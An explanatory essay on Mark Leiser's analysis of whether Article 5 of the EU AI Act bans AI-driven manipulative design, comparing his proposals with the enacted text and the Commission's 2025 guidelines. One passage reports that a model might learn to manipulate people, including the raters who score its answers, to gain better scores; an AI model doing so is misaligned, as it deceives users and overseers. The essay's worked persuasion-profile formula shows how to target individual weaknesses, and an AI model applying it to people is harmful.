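# Mark Leiser on psychological patterns and Article 5 of the EU AI Act

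## The article, its author and the law it examines

Dark patterns are designs on websites and apps that lead users to act in ways they did not intend, usually to the operator's benefit. Examples include an airline website that ticks the insurance box in advance and a subscription service that hides the cancel button. The design ethicist Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010. European regulators have since acted against such designs under consumer and data protection law, and several newer EU statutes include rules against them.

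Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans a short list of AI practices. Two of the bans concern systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, though the Act does not regulate web design as such. In *Psychological Patterns and Article 5 of the AI Act*, Leiser (2024) asked whether those two bans cover manipulation that is not visible on a screen. He uses "deceptive design" for the whole field, from ticked boxes to the algorithms behind them, and "psychological patterns" for deceptive design, often AI-driven, that exploits users' psychological weaknesses. He concludes that Article 5 could cover these patterns better than other EU law does, but that its wording is so vague that courts may need to clarify it.

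Mark Leiser was then at the Amsterdam Law and Technology Institute of VU Amsterdam. He is also the legal expert behind deceptive.design, a website that collects regulators' decisions on dark patterns, which he runs with Brignull and others. The site's profile of him, Deceptive Patterns' *Dr Mark Leiser*, now describes him as a consultant and a visiting professor at the Riga Graduate School of Law, and lists the European Commission's consumer law team and the OECD among the bodies his work has informed.

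The article went through three versions while the law was still changing. The earliest, Leiser (2023), *Psychological Patterns and Article 5 of the AI Act Proposal*, is a working paper dated 13 November 2023, about four weeks before negotiators agreed on the text of the Act. A preview of the revised article followed in February 2024. Leiser then published the article in the first issue of the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation*, on pages 5 to 23.

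### Interface and architecture

Leiser's argument depends on a distinction between two places where manipulation can occur. The first is the user interface, which is what the user sees, hears and operates. His example is Ryanair's website, which pre-selected extra purchases that a customer might not want. Anyone who looks at the page carefully can find the pre-selected extras.

The system architecture is the code, data and algorithms behind the interface, which users cannot inspect. Leiser and Santos (2024), in *Dark Patterns, Enforcement, and the Emerging Digital Design Acquis*, give the example of Google, which kept storing time-stamped location data after users had switched location tracking off. The setting looked ordinary on screen, and the deception lay in what the code did afterwards. Google paid nearly $392 million in 2022 to settle an American case over the practice.

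Leiser and his co-author Cristiana Santos, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, turned this distinction into three tiers:

- **Visible patterns** are open to anyone who looks: pre-selected options, constant nagging, misleading countdown clocks.
- **Darker patterns** take some investigation. In a Spanish decision of 2019 against the airline Vueling, third-party cookies carried the label "technically essential" and so stayed in place after users had rejected everything.
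- **Darkest patterns** sit in the architecture. An algorithm might learn which kind of pressure works on a particular user and then apply it.

Leiser and Santos divide the darkest patterns further into two groups. Some follow fixed rules, so an outside auditor with access to the code could work out what they do. Others use machine learning and can give different outputs for the same input, and detecting them requires inside information.

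The tiers rank patterns by how hard they are to detect. Leiser and Santos state expressly that the ranking does not reflect severity. A visible countdown clock that frightens someone into an expensive purchase may do more damage than a hidden algorithm that keeps someone else watching for ten more minutes. But the tiers' names suggest a ranking by severity, and Leiser himself calls the patterns in the architecture "the most pernicious". Confusing difficulty of detection with severity matters for Article 5 because both bans require significant harm, and a well-hidden pattern may cause very little.

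Leiser and Santos reviewed about 118 decisions by data protection, consumer and competition authorities, collected up to the end of January 2023. They picked out the practices that resembled known dark patterns and used their own expertise to label them with the OECD's categories. They did not try to cover every decision or to count how many concerned dark patterns. The result is a reasonable picture of what regulators pursue, but none of the decisions involved a darkest pattern. The decisions are therefore evidence for only two of the tiers. The case for the third comes from writing on algorithms and behavioural psychology, with the Google settlement as a rare real example.

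Leiser and Santos take the gap as a sign that regulators look at interfaces and neglect what lies beneath them. They may be right, but the darkest patterns may also be less common than the theory suggests. They concede that there is no substantial evidence that personalised dark patterns aimed at individual vulnerabilities are widely used.

### Five categories of manipulation

In his own article Leiser sorts the techniques by how they work on the user. He lists twenty and distributes them over five categories.

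| Category | How it works | One technique |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory manipulation | Sights and sounds shift mood or attention, often unnoticed | Background audio with a rhythm that changes the listener's mood |
| Algorithmic manipulation | Software adapts content or timing to the user's past behaviour | Latency manipulation: the system responds more slowly at a decisive moment, such as an opt-out |
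| Behavioural conditioning | Rewards and penalties build habits over time | Manipulative feedback: the system gives or withholds feedback to steer the user |
| System dependency and control | The service becomes hard to leave or refuse | Control over updates: the operator changes functions in the name of "improvements" |
| Structural manipulation | The organisation of data and access puts the user at a disadvantage | Unequal access: the operator holds back data or features until the user pays |

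The five categories overlap, and Leiser places ten of the twenty techniques in two of them. They are also very broad. They include network effects, meaning that a service gains value as more people join it, and the choice between a centralised and a decentralised system, neither of which is manipulative in itself. Background audio and colour reach the user through the interface, even where an algorithm selects them, so the categories do not fully match the architecture that Leiser is mainly concerned with.

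The experiment Leiser describes in most detail concerns "persuasion profiles", records of which kinds of appeal work on which person. The researcher Maurits Kaptein and colleagues had participants fill in a questionnaire on their susceptibility to persuasion, then sent them text messages while they tried to snack less. Messages that matched a participant's profile had more effect than those that did not. Leiser treats this as practical proof of what system design can do to behaviour. The study supports the claim that tailored persuasion works better than untailored persuasion, but it is not evidence of harm, since the messages were part of a regimen meant to reduce snacking. It also illustrates the division between interface and architecture, because participants could read the messages without seeing why they had received those particular ones.

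### Where the Digital Services Act stops

Leiser's question about the AI Act would be much less urgent if existing law already covered the architecture. The obvious candidate is Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries. It bars online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions.

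Leiser thinks the ban in Article 25 of the Digital Services Act falls short because it applies to the online interface and misses any deception below the surface. He compares it to a rule that dictates a homeowner's paint and curtains but ignores the foundations. The ban also binds only online platforms, not the other services that the Act regulates, and it excludes practices that the General Data Protection Regulation or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers. Leiser and Santos believe those two laws cover almost every dark pattern identified so far, which would leave fairly few for Article 25, such as infinite scroll and autoplay.

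Leiser and Santos also raise another reading of Article 25. Recital 67, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to the structure, design and "functionalities" of an interface. Hidden algorithms and data practices could count as functionalities, in which case Article 25 would cover them. Leiser and Santos think a judge would have to interpret the text creatively to reach that conclusion.

The argument that a recommendation algorithm counts as an online interface may be underrated. The Act defines an online interface as "any software, including a website or a part thereof", along with applications, and a recommendation algorithm is certainly software. A court could reach that result by reading the definition literally. But the recital is largely concerned with how a service presents choices, so "functionalities" more naturally means the way buttons and forms behave. Leiser's article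 is too quick to treat this open question as settled.

Under Article 35, the largest platforms must also reduce systemic risks, if necessary by adapting the design, features or functioning of their services. This clearly covers more than the user interface, but it requires platforms to manage risk and does not ban any particular pattern.

### What Article 5 prohibits

The two AI Act bans each apply to an "AI system", wherever in the system the technique is used, and neither mentions an interface. This wording is the basis for Leiser's hope.

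Article 5(1)(a) prohibits placing on the EU market, putting into service or using an AI system that influences people below the level of their awareness or through "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques. The prohibition applies only if the aim or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

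Article 5(1)(b) forbids the same actors to supply or use an AI system that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Here too, the aim or effect must be to materially distort behaviour, and the system must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. But the technique need not be subliminal or deceptive, and there is no separate test of whether the person could still make an informed decision, so an open appeal to a child's weaknesses could qualify.

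The Commission's 2021 proposal was narrower. Its first ban covered only subliminal techniques, and its second protected people whose vulnerability came from age or physical or mental disability. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques to amendments from the European Parliament. The final text also replaced the proposal's requirement of "physical or psychological harm" with "significant harm", which removed the limit to two kinds of harm and added a threshold of seriousness.

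Leiser worked from a leaked draft of the final agreement, which he calls "the finalised text", rather than the enacted law. His quotation of Article 5(1)(a) is close to the adopted version, with one substantive difference. It covers a system that is "likely" to cause significant harm, where the Act has "reasonably likely". Leiser discusses "reasonably likely" as a feature of the Council's negotiating text and suspects that it lowers the threshold. It could just as well raise the threshold, since a court might require reasons for considering the harm likely.

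The older drafts led to a more serious error in his analysis. In places he writes that manipulation must be both subliminal and harmful to fall under the ban. That was true of the 2021 proposal, but in the text he quotes, and in the Act, a purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique is enough even if the user is fully aware of it.

Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, the two institutions signed it on 13 June, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July, according to European Sources Online, an index of EU documents. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. The manipulation and exploitation bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the chapter on penalties since 2 August 2025, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide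 annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is the Act's maximum fine, according to Inhumain's online guide, *EU AI Act*. The Commission issued non-binding guidelines on the bans in February 2025.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, has since amended Article 5 to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Under the amended Article 113, those bans apply from 2 December 2026. The regulation left points (a) and (b) unchanged, and their current wording also appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke. But it changed who enforces them by giving the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising the providers of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines,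 where many of the patterns that worry Leiser would be found.

The amendment bears directly on his question. When authorities decide whether a provider is responsible for a system that produces the newly banned images, they must look at the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities". Article 5 now mentions both architecture and user-facing functions, but only for the new bans. A lawyer could argue from this that all of Article 5 covers a system's architecture as well as its interface. An opponent could reply that legislators mentioned architecture here but chose not to for manipulation. The second argument is weaker, because points (a) and (b) were never limited to the interface.

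## Which manipulative designs Article 5 catches and which it misses

Neither ban stops at the user interface, so whether Article 5 covers a hidden design depends on the rest of its wording. Leiser breaks Article 5(1)(a) down into six conditions, and a practice escapes the ban if it fails any one of them:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
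3. The aim or effect of the techniques is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group.
4. The distortion appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision.
5. The person or group takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
6. That decision does significant harm to them or to others, or is likely to. (The Act has "reasonably likely".)

For Article 5(1)(b) he lists four:

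1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system exploits vulnerabilities of a person or specific group due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
3. The aim or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of that person or of someone in that group.
4. The distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or another.

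*What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023), a paper funded by Huawei, points out that Article 5's language about distorted behaviour and informed decisions is nearly the same as the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive's definition of material distortion. Under that directive, a trader distorts consumers' behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they enter a transaction they would otherwise have avoided. The directive dates from 2005, so courts have some experience to draw on.

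Leiser pays little attention to the requirement that a design use an AI system, though it excludes a good deal. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, so code that follows a programmer's fixed instructions does not qualify. Google stored location data after users had switched tracking off, which is the clearest real case of deception in a system's architecture. It appears to have done this with fixed-instruction code, and if so, Article 5 would not have applied.

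### An inaudible sound

Leiser imagines an AI system that detects when a user is getting bored and plays an imperceptible sound to keep them online. Such a sound is subliminal on any definition, and the operator clearly means to change the user's behaviour, but it is much less certain that the sound would do so.

Leiser and Santos cite a 2004 meta-analysis by Trappey and Woodside, which pooled the results of earlier experiments and found that subliminal stimuli had a negligible and statistically non-significant effect. According to Bermúdez and colleagues, researchers agree that any effects are much weaker than popular accounts assume. These effects tend to vanish within a tenth of a second and seem to trigger only actions that the person already intends. A stimulus that one person cannot perceive may also be obvious to another, or to the same person when less tired.

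In *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, an opinion piece for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Grady concludes that the ban is unnecessary. He notes that the famous 1957 story about a hidden cinema message raising popcorn sales was a hoax. But he was writing about the 2021 proposal, which covered only subliminal techniques.

Some evidence points the other way. Bermúdez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a car signalled its energy use through faint vibrations in the seat and seatbelt. People drove more economically, even those who said they had not noticed the vibrations. That is a small change towards a goal most drivers would accept, which is very different from a decision against their own interests. Still, a bored user who is half inclined to stay may be the kind of person a weak stimulus could influence.

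On Leiser's list, a sound that changes nobody's decision escapes the ban, whatever the operator intended. A sound that does change decisions is banned only if it also causes significant harm, which another half hour online rarely will. The same technique could cause such harm in another setting. Bermúdez and colleagues report that briefings accompanying the Commission's 2021 proposal gave the hypothetical example of an inaudible sound in a lorry cab that pushes the driver to keep going for longer than is safe.

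### A slowed opt-out

In another of Leiser's examples, a system responds more slowly when a user tries to opt out, to make the user hesitate or give up. The user notices the delay, so it is not subliminal in the ordinary sense. But the enacted text also covers purposefully manipulative techniques, and an operator who builds in a delay to wear people down is using one.

The example may also fail to meet other requirements of Article 5. A fixed delay for everyone does not need an AI system, though software that learns how long each user will wait before giving up probably counts as one. The delay also seems unlikely to impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because the user knows what she wants and just finds it tiresome to get. A regulator could answer that she is misinformed about the cause, because she thinks the site is overloaded and decides to come back later, when it will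 be just as slow. That argument is strongest where the screen displays a false explanation.

According to Leiser, users are harmed by losing privacy and by agreeing to terms they do not want. For most users this harm would be minor, though it could be significant if, for example, the data revealed an illness to an employer. Data protection law is the better tool here because companies can breach its consent rules without causing significant harm. Leiser and Santos found a long series of decisions against companies that made consent harder to refuse or withdraw than to give.

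### Messages matched to a persuasion profile

The snacking experiment Leiser relies on was small. In *Adaptive persuasive systems* (2012), Kaptein and colleagues reported validating their questionnaire on 215 people and then running the text-message trial with 73. Snacking fell more with messages matched to a person's scores than with random or deliberately mismatched ones. The trial lasted two weeks, too short to show a lasting change of habit.

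Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, ran a larger test over six months with 1,129 users of a commercial fitness service. Users wore an activity monitor and had to connect it to a computer to upload their data. Those who forgot received reminder emails, each built on one of six principles of persuasion, such as authority (an expert recommends it) or consensus (other people do it). The emails became more effective when the system adapted them to each user's past responses. Kaptein and van Halteren also cite earlier research in which appeals to authority worked on average but backfired with up to 35% of people.

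The profile itself is a set of running estimates, one for each principle. Suppose that a user has received *n* appeals to authority, that *k* of them succeeded, and that such appeals succeed at a rate of *μ* among users generally. The estimate for this user is then:

(*k* + *Mμ*) / (*n* + *M*)

*M* sets the weight of the general rate. If authority works 70% of the time in general but only 3 times out of 10 with this user, and *M* is 10, the estimate is (3 + 7) / 20, or 50%. The general rate matters less as the user's record grows. To choose the next message, the software draws a random value for each principle from the range its estimate allows and uses the principle with the highest draw. This favours principles that have worked but keeps trying those with little data.

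This matters for the legal test because the software finds a particular user's weak spot, so no person has to decide to exploit it. An operator might argue that the result is not "purposefully" manipulative, although the operator chose to build a system that looks for weak spots.

Evidence from advertising supports the same conclusion but is less certain. Bermúdez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook users saw make-up adverts written for either extroverts or introverts. Adverts that fitted the user's predicted personality produced 50% more purchases than untargeted ones, but other researchers have criticised the method.

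Language models have since made it easy to write a different message for every user. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (Kong, 2025) reviews studies in which models wrote messages about as persuasive as people's, and newer models outperformed older ones. Those findings are from 2023 and 2024, so today's models may well be more persuasive. But the findings concern AI-written messages in general, and a model that writes persuasively for everyone may not gain much from knowing who the reader is.

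An AI system that matches messages to people's profiles could meet every condition in Article 5(1)(a) except significant harm, at least if a court regards covert tailoring as manipulative. Buying a lipstick because of a tailored advert does not cause significant harm. Leiser's own variations are more serious. In one, a system discovers that a user gives in to time pressure and repeatedly subjects him to it. In another, a system gets people with dyslexia or dyscalculia (a difficulty with numbers) to sign contracts by presenting offers with complicated wording or confusing figures.

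The dyslexia case is the strongest in Leiser's article, and it belongs under Article 5(1)(b). Both conditions are plausibly disabilities, the ban on exploiting disabilities applies even when the technique is not hidden, and an unaffordable contract could well count as significant harm.

### Lock-in and forced updates

Leiser's table lists eleven techniques as operating "beyond consciousness", with the harm each might cause. It includes lock-in, which makes a service hard to leave, and the operator's control over updates, but users can notice both. For example, someone who cannot move ten years of photographs to another service usually knows it.

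More of the techniques in Leiser's table count as subliminal if the term depends on whether people are aware of how an influence works, and not just on whether they perceive it. Bermúdez and colleagues propose calling a technique subliminal if people are likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs. This definition could cover the table's colour schemes and hidden repetition. It would cover lock-in only at the start, when a new user cannot foresee how hard it will be to leave.

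Lock-in fails the legal test for more basic reasons. The cause is usually a file format, a contract or a closed range of products, not an AI system. A user who stays because leaving is expensive makes an informed decision between bad options. A forced update may leave the user with no decision to distort. The exception is an operator who describes an update as an improvement to get consent to wider data sharing. This is deceptive, but the test would still require an AI system to carry out the deception.

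Other EU laws deal with lock-in more directly. Leiser and Santos point to the Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms from making unsubscribing unnecessarily difficult, and to the Data Act, which lets users of connected products share their data with other providers.

### Gradual change in preferences

Leiser also wants the law to consider how AI may change what people want over time, as well as what they do at a given moment. Recommendation systems, which generally count as AI systems, are the obvious candidates. Bermúdez and colleagues cite research suggesting that these systems can change users' preferences instead of learning to satisfy them.

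The first difficulty is the purpose requirement in Article 5(1)(a). A system that maximises viewing time may shift people's tastes as a side effect. The provision covers unintended distortion, since the "effect" of distorting behaviour is enough, but the technique must still be subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive.

A regulator would also struggle to identify the decision that the person would not otherwise have taken. Two years of steady influence may produce hundreds of small decisions, none of them harmful alone and each in line with what the person wanted by then. To prove that the system changed those decisions, the regulator would have to compare the person with similar people who had not used it, or had used a different version. The companies hold most of these comparisons, because they routinely test changes on some users before others. Of Leiser's five examples, Article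 5 handles this one worst, even though the harm could be serious.

### Which gaps remain

Leiser finds four weaknesses in the wording of Article 5. The Act does not define "beyond consciousness" or harm. Regulators will struggle to prove that a hidden influence caused a particular harm. Slight or slow influences may never cause harm tangible enough to count.

The vagueness of "beyond consciousness" matters much less than Leiser thinks, because a manipulative or deceptive technique need not be subliminal under Article 5. He relies on the 2021 wording most clearly in a separate checklist for deciding whether the Act covers a technique. The checklist requires subliminal manipulation, physical or psychological harm, and a vulnerable group as the target. This merges the two bans in the 2021 draft into one that is narrower than either.

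Leiser's history of the drafting contains a related error. He writes that the Council's version, like Parliament's, covered purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and effects on groups. The Council's text of November 2022, as Bermúdez and colleagues quote it, covered only subliminal techniques, did not mention groups and kept the phrase "physical or psychological harm". Leiser is right that it included the words "reasonably likely". The Council also could not have "maintained" Parliament's broader scope, because Parliament did not adopt its amendments until June 2023.

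The correct history helps Leiser's case. The Council's text was limited to subliminal techniques, Parliament's was broader, and negotiators chose Parliament's. A court would therefore have good reason to give "manipulative or deceptive" its own meaning.

This narrows several of the gaps Leiser identifies. He fears that adverts targeted with biometric data would escape the ban because people can perceive them, but the enacted text can cover visible techniques if they are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The same reasoning applies to a practice that Bermúdez and colleagues describe at Uber, which discouraged drivers from ending their shifts by telling them how close they were to an arbitrary earnings target. Although drivers could read these messages, the ban might well apply if an AI system chose them and they kept exhausted drivers on the road.

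The Act does not define "manipulative" either, so some of the vagueness has only shifted to that word. Kong quotes a definition of manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. A court that adopted this definition would make concealment part of the test again, but only in the looser sense that the user does not see what the operator is doing.

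The ban no longer uses the term "psychological harm", so Leiser's complaint that the final text leaves it undefined is out of date. "Significant harm" is also undefined, but it is broad enough to include financial loss. Leiser and Santos mention suggestions that it might also cover lost time, addiction or damage to the democratic process.

It is hard to tell which kinds of political influence Article 5 covers. Bermúdez and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which reordering the same 30 search results shifted voting preferences by more than 20%. That is a large effect, but it is difficult to say who was harmed or how much.

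Leiser's concerns about causation and about slow or slight effects still apply after the correction. Because Article 5 covers harm that is "reasonably likely", a regulator does not have to wait until the harm has happened, but must still show how the system would cause it.

### How common is hidden manipulation?

There is still little evidence that manipulation built into a system's architecture is common. Leiser and Santos reply that the patterns they call "darkest" may be missing from regulators' decisions because the available evidence is incomplete or because regulators have limited capacity to enforce the law.

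Their explanation is plausible. To detect personalised manipulation from outside, investigators would have to run many automated visitors with different settings and compare what each one receives. Even then, any differences might come from routine product tests, the passage of time or chance. But they could give the same explanation if such patterns hardly existed. Grady quotes a writer who supports regulating subliminal AI but still found it difficult "to point to or even conceive of a concrete AI system" that uses subliminal techniques.

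In any case, the decisions are a poor guide to what Article 5 will catch, because the authorities made them at least two years before the bans began to apply, under laws that focus on consent, information and commercial practices.

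## How Leiser would read Article 5, and how the Commission reads it

Leiser responds to the vague wording of Article 5 by rewriting both bans. He says courts "should find a way to" adopt his version by interpretation. He then makes five recommendations, which he presents as additional provisions to clarify and strengthen the Act.

Leiser's version of point (a) covers AI systems that influence people "at a subconscious level" to substantially alter their behaviour. His version of point (b) covers systems "purposefully designed" to exploit the vulnerabilities of certain groups, including by playing on a person's suggestibility or cognitive biases. Some of his changes widen the enacted bans and others narrow them.

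| Element | Enacted text | Leiser's version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique in (a) | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Influence at a subconscious level | Narrower |
| Aim or effect in (a) | Either is enough | The technique works "to substantially alter behaviour"; no mention of effect | Possibly narrower |
| Decision in (a) | The system impairs the ability to make an informed decision, and the person decides differently | No equivalent | Wider |
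| Exploitation in (b) | The system exploits a vulnerability | The maker purposefully designed it to do so | Narrower |
| Protected people in (b) | Vulnerable through age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Groups with a particular age, capacity "or other distinct attributes" | Wider |
| Likelihood of harm | Harm has happened or is reasonably likely | Harm is likely, or the system "has the potential to cause" it | Wider |
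| Kind of harm | Any kind, if significant | Physical or psychological, however slight | Wider on severity, narrower on kind |

The narrower parts would exclude cases that Leiser cares about. In his dyslexia example, a system leads people to sign contracts they have misunderstood, and the harm is mainly financial. The enacted text covers that harm if it is significant, but Leiser's version covers it only if the debt also makes the victim ill or distressed. The words "purposefully designed" could also exclude software that builds persuasion profiles, because it finds each user's weak spot by trial and error and could end up putting the most pressure on elderly people without anyone having planned it.

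The phrase "has the potential to cause" is too broad. Almost any popular app could cause some psychological harm to someone, and Leiser sets no minimum severity for that harm. Companies facing the Act's highest fines would struggle to tell what they had to avoid.

### Personality and other psychological traits

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman had already made much the same five recommendations, along with others, in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which responded to the amendments Parliament adopted in June 2023. The footnotes in the February 2024 preview of Leiser's article cite an earlier paper by Franklin and others, but not this one.

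Leiser asks for a definition of "personality traits" because of Parliament's amendments, which included known or predicted personality traits among the vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b). The enacted point (b) does not mention them, but the phrase still appears in Article 5(1)(d), which concerns predictions that someone will commit a crime.

"Personality traits" would have been difficult to define anyway. Franklin and colleagues describe two competing models of personality, one with five traits, including extraversion and neuroticism, and another that adds a sixth, honesty-humility. They would replace "personality traits" with "psychological traits", meaning relatively stable characteristics measured directly or inferred from data.

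Leiser also wants the wider term so that the Act covers suggestibility and "nudgeability", which is how strongly the presentation of options affects a person's choice. But Franklin and colleagues concede that such traits are less stable than personality, so these traits might not meet the paper's own definition. Negotiators also left out Parliament's reference to personality traits, so a court could hardly read an even broader category into point (b).

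### Rival definitions of the three techniques

Leiser defines subliminal techniques as attempts to influence people that bypass their conscious awareness, including through stimuli they cannot perceive. He does not say whether people must be unaware of the stimulus itself or only of how it influences them, as Bermúdez and colleagues' broader definition allows. Franklin and colleagues prefer the broader definition, and would then ask whether the technique significantly reduces a person's capacity to act on their own values and whether it increases the risk of harm.

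For manipulation, Leiser proposes "deliberate design choices intended to alter behaviour covertly". This puts the intention in the designer's mind. Franklin and colleagues look for it in the system's behaviour, drawing on earlier research. On their account, an AI system aims at an outcome if:

1. it could have acted differently;
2. it can recognise when the outcome occurs;
3. it predicts that its action will lead to the outcome;
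4. the outcome is advantageous to it, for example because it earns a reward in training.

The fitness service's reminder emails seem to meet all four conditions. The software could choose from six principles of persuasion, recorded whether each message worked, estimated the chance of success and favoured messages that succeeded. A regulator could establish this from the code and records without finding out what the designers intended. But the emails only reminded people to upload their exercise data, so meeting the conditions shows purposeful influence, not wrongdoing.

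Franklin and colleagues also consider how covert the influence is, but they warn against relying on covertness alone, since people can recognise a guilt trip and still give in to it. Leiser's definition requires covertness, so it would exclude guilt trips and might exclude his own example of a slowed opt-out, where the user notices the delay.

Leiser limits deception to false impressions of a system's functionality or performance. That would cover a chatbot that exaggerates its medical expertise, but not one that lies about an investment. Franklin and colleagues' definition also covers a system's goals and effects, but it requires intention and likely significant harm. The Act separately requires significant harm, so a court would gain nothing by including it in the definition of deception.

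### Preferences and informed decisions

Leiser wants the Act to cover systems "designed to alter human preferences in ways that could lead to harm". Franklin and colleagues explain how such a change could happen. A recommendation system learns what someone likes and adjusts what it shows her. This changes what she does, which then shapes what she likes. The harm may come much later than the influence. Franklin and colleagues would ban systems that "purposefully and materially" distort preferences. Neither proposal fits the most likely case, a system built to maximise viewing time that changes people's tastes as a side effect.

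Leiser's standard for an informed decision is "a complete understanding of all relevant information, outcomes, and alternatives", free of distortion by AI. Hardly any ordinary decision meets it. People take out mortgages without knowing what interest rates will do, and book hotels without comparing every hotel in town.

The standard would also make the test in Article 5(1)(a) unworkable, because that test depends on whether a system appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. If nobody had that ability to begin with, a company could argue that its system impaired nothing, and a regulator could argue that every decision involving AI was uninformed. Franklin and colleagues ask for "full comprehension", which is just as unrealistic, but they also speak of "sufficient" information, a standard that a court could apply.

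### What courts could adopt

Although Leiser addresses courts, much of his proposal would need new legislation. The Act does not define "subliminal", "manipulative", "deceptive" or "informed decision", so courts must interpret these terms and could borrow from Leiser. They could also treat a change in preferences as the means by which a system distorts behaviour. But they could not delete "significant", replace "reasonably likely" with "has the potential", or add "other distinct attributes" to a closed list.

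Legislators could make those changes. The Act requires a continuing review of Article 5, and the European Union referred to that duty in 2026 when it added the bans on AI-generated sexual images.

### Which techniques the Commission includes

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission says authorities should read the bans narrowly, because violations interfere most with the freedoms of others and carry the highest fines, but some of its own readings are broad.

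The Commission considers a technique subliminal if people remain unaware of the influence, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions, values or opinions. This is very close to the broader definition that Bermúdez and colleagues propose. The Commission's examples include images that flash past too quickly to register, masked sounds, and misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that users miss another. They also include "temporal manipulation", which alters users' sense of time and makes them impatient or dependent. Leiser lists the same technique with similar effects, but the Commission does not cite him for it.

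This goes a long way towards settling what "beyond consciousness" means. Leiser's inaudible sound would count, provided that it could influence behaviour at all.

The Commission defines purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, or that "objectively aim" to do so. The techniques typically exploit cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses, and people may be unable to resist them even when aware of them. One example is an advertising system that secretly reads consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. The ban could also cover Leiser's biometric adverts, but only if the buyer suffers significant harm.

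The Commission also reads Article 5 as covering systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. A model might learn to manipulate from its training data, or because manipulating the people who rate its answers leads to better scores. This reading supports Leiser's hope that Article 5 covers the system architecture, because such behaviour comes from the model rather than the design of a screen.

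A company could object that the ban covers unintended effects but still requires the technique itself to be "purposefully" manipulative. The Commission partly accepts this by excluding incidental manipulation from the ban if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. A court that followed the Commission's advice to read the bans narrowly might go further and require a human purpose.

The Commission defines deception as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and undermining their autonomy. This definition is wider than Leiser's and covers a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to obtain money. Leiser's version of point (a) would probably not cover that fraud, because the victim consciously hears and acts on a false request. The Commission generally excludes generative AI's accidental errors where the provider has warned users and built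 in safeguards.

### Whose vulnerabilities count

The Commission limits Article 5(1)(b) to its three listed grounds. Loneliness does not qualify because anyone may experience it, and suggestibility presumably would not qualify for the same reason. Exploiting either could still fall under point (a) if the technique is manipulative. The guidelines therefore address part of Leiser's concern about psychological traits, but through point (a), which has more conditions than point (b).

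Social or economic situation covers more than permanent poverty and may include debt, temporary unemployment and migration status. An algorithm that directs adverts for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes could break the ban, while one that selects customers by their brand of phone would not.

The Commission is more cautious about intention here. In its view, a system that disadvantages poor people because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them. It may exploit them if the company knows that the system discriminates unlawfully and is likely to cause significant harm, but does not correct it. This test is still less demanding than Leiser's "purposefully designed", since a company can become responsible for discrimination it discovers only after release.

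### Slow influence, harm and proof

The Commission answers several of Leiser's worries about gradual influence. It includes effects on opinions and beliefs, accepts that psychological harm can build up over time, and says that the ban does not depend on when the harm appears. It also refers to causing people "to behave in a way or to take a decision", where the Act mentions only a decision. The broader wording would help a regulator who can show a harmful habit but cannot identify when the user chose it. But it adds to the Act's text, and a court might reject it.

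The Commission recognises physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, alone or in combination. Authorities should judge whether harm is significant by its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, any cumulative effects, and the vulnerability of the people affected. Bruises and temporary discomfort are usually too minor to qualify. This weakens Leiser's complaint that the Act leaves harm undefined, though the Commission gives no figures for what counts as significant.

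Article 5 remains hard to apply to slight influences. The Commission treats the number of victims as relevant, but says that the effects on individuals must always be "material and significant". If a system tricked a million people out of two euros each, the total loss would be large, but each person's loss would be small. Consumer law is better suited to that case because it has no such threshold.

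The guidelines make causation easier to prove. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, authorities need only show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. The Commission takes a similar approach to Article 5(1)(a) and allows authorities to consider a particular person where the manipulation is personalised. It also asks only that people understand the relevant information, options, risks and benefits, and the system's possible effects. That is more realistic than the complete understanding Leiser asks for, although few users know how a recommendation system affects them.

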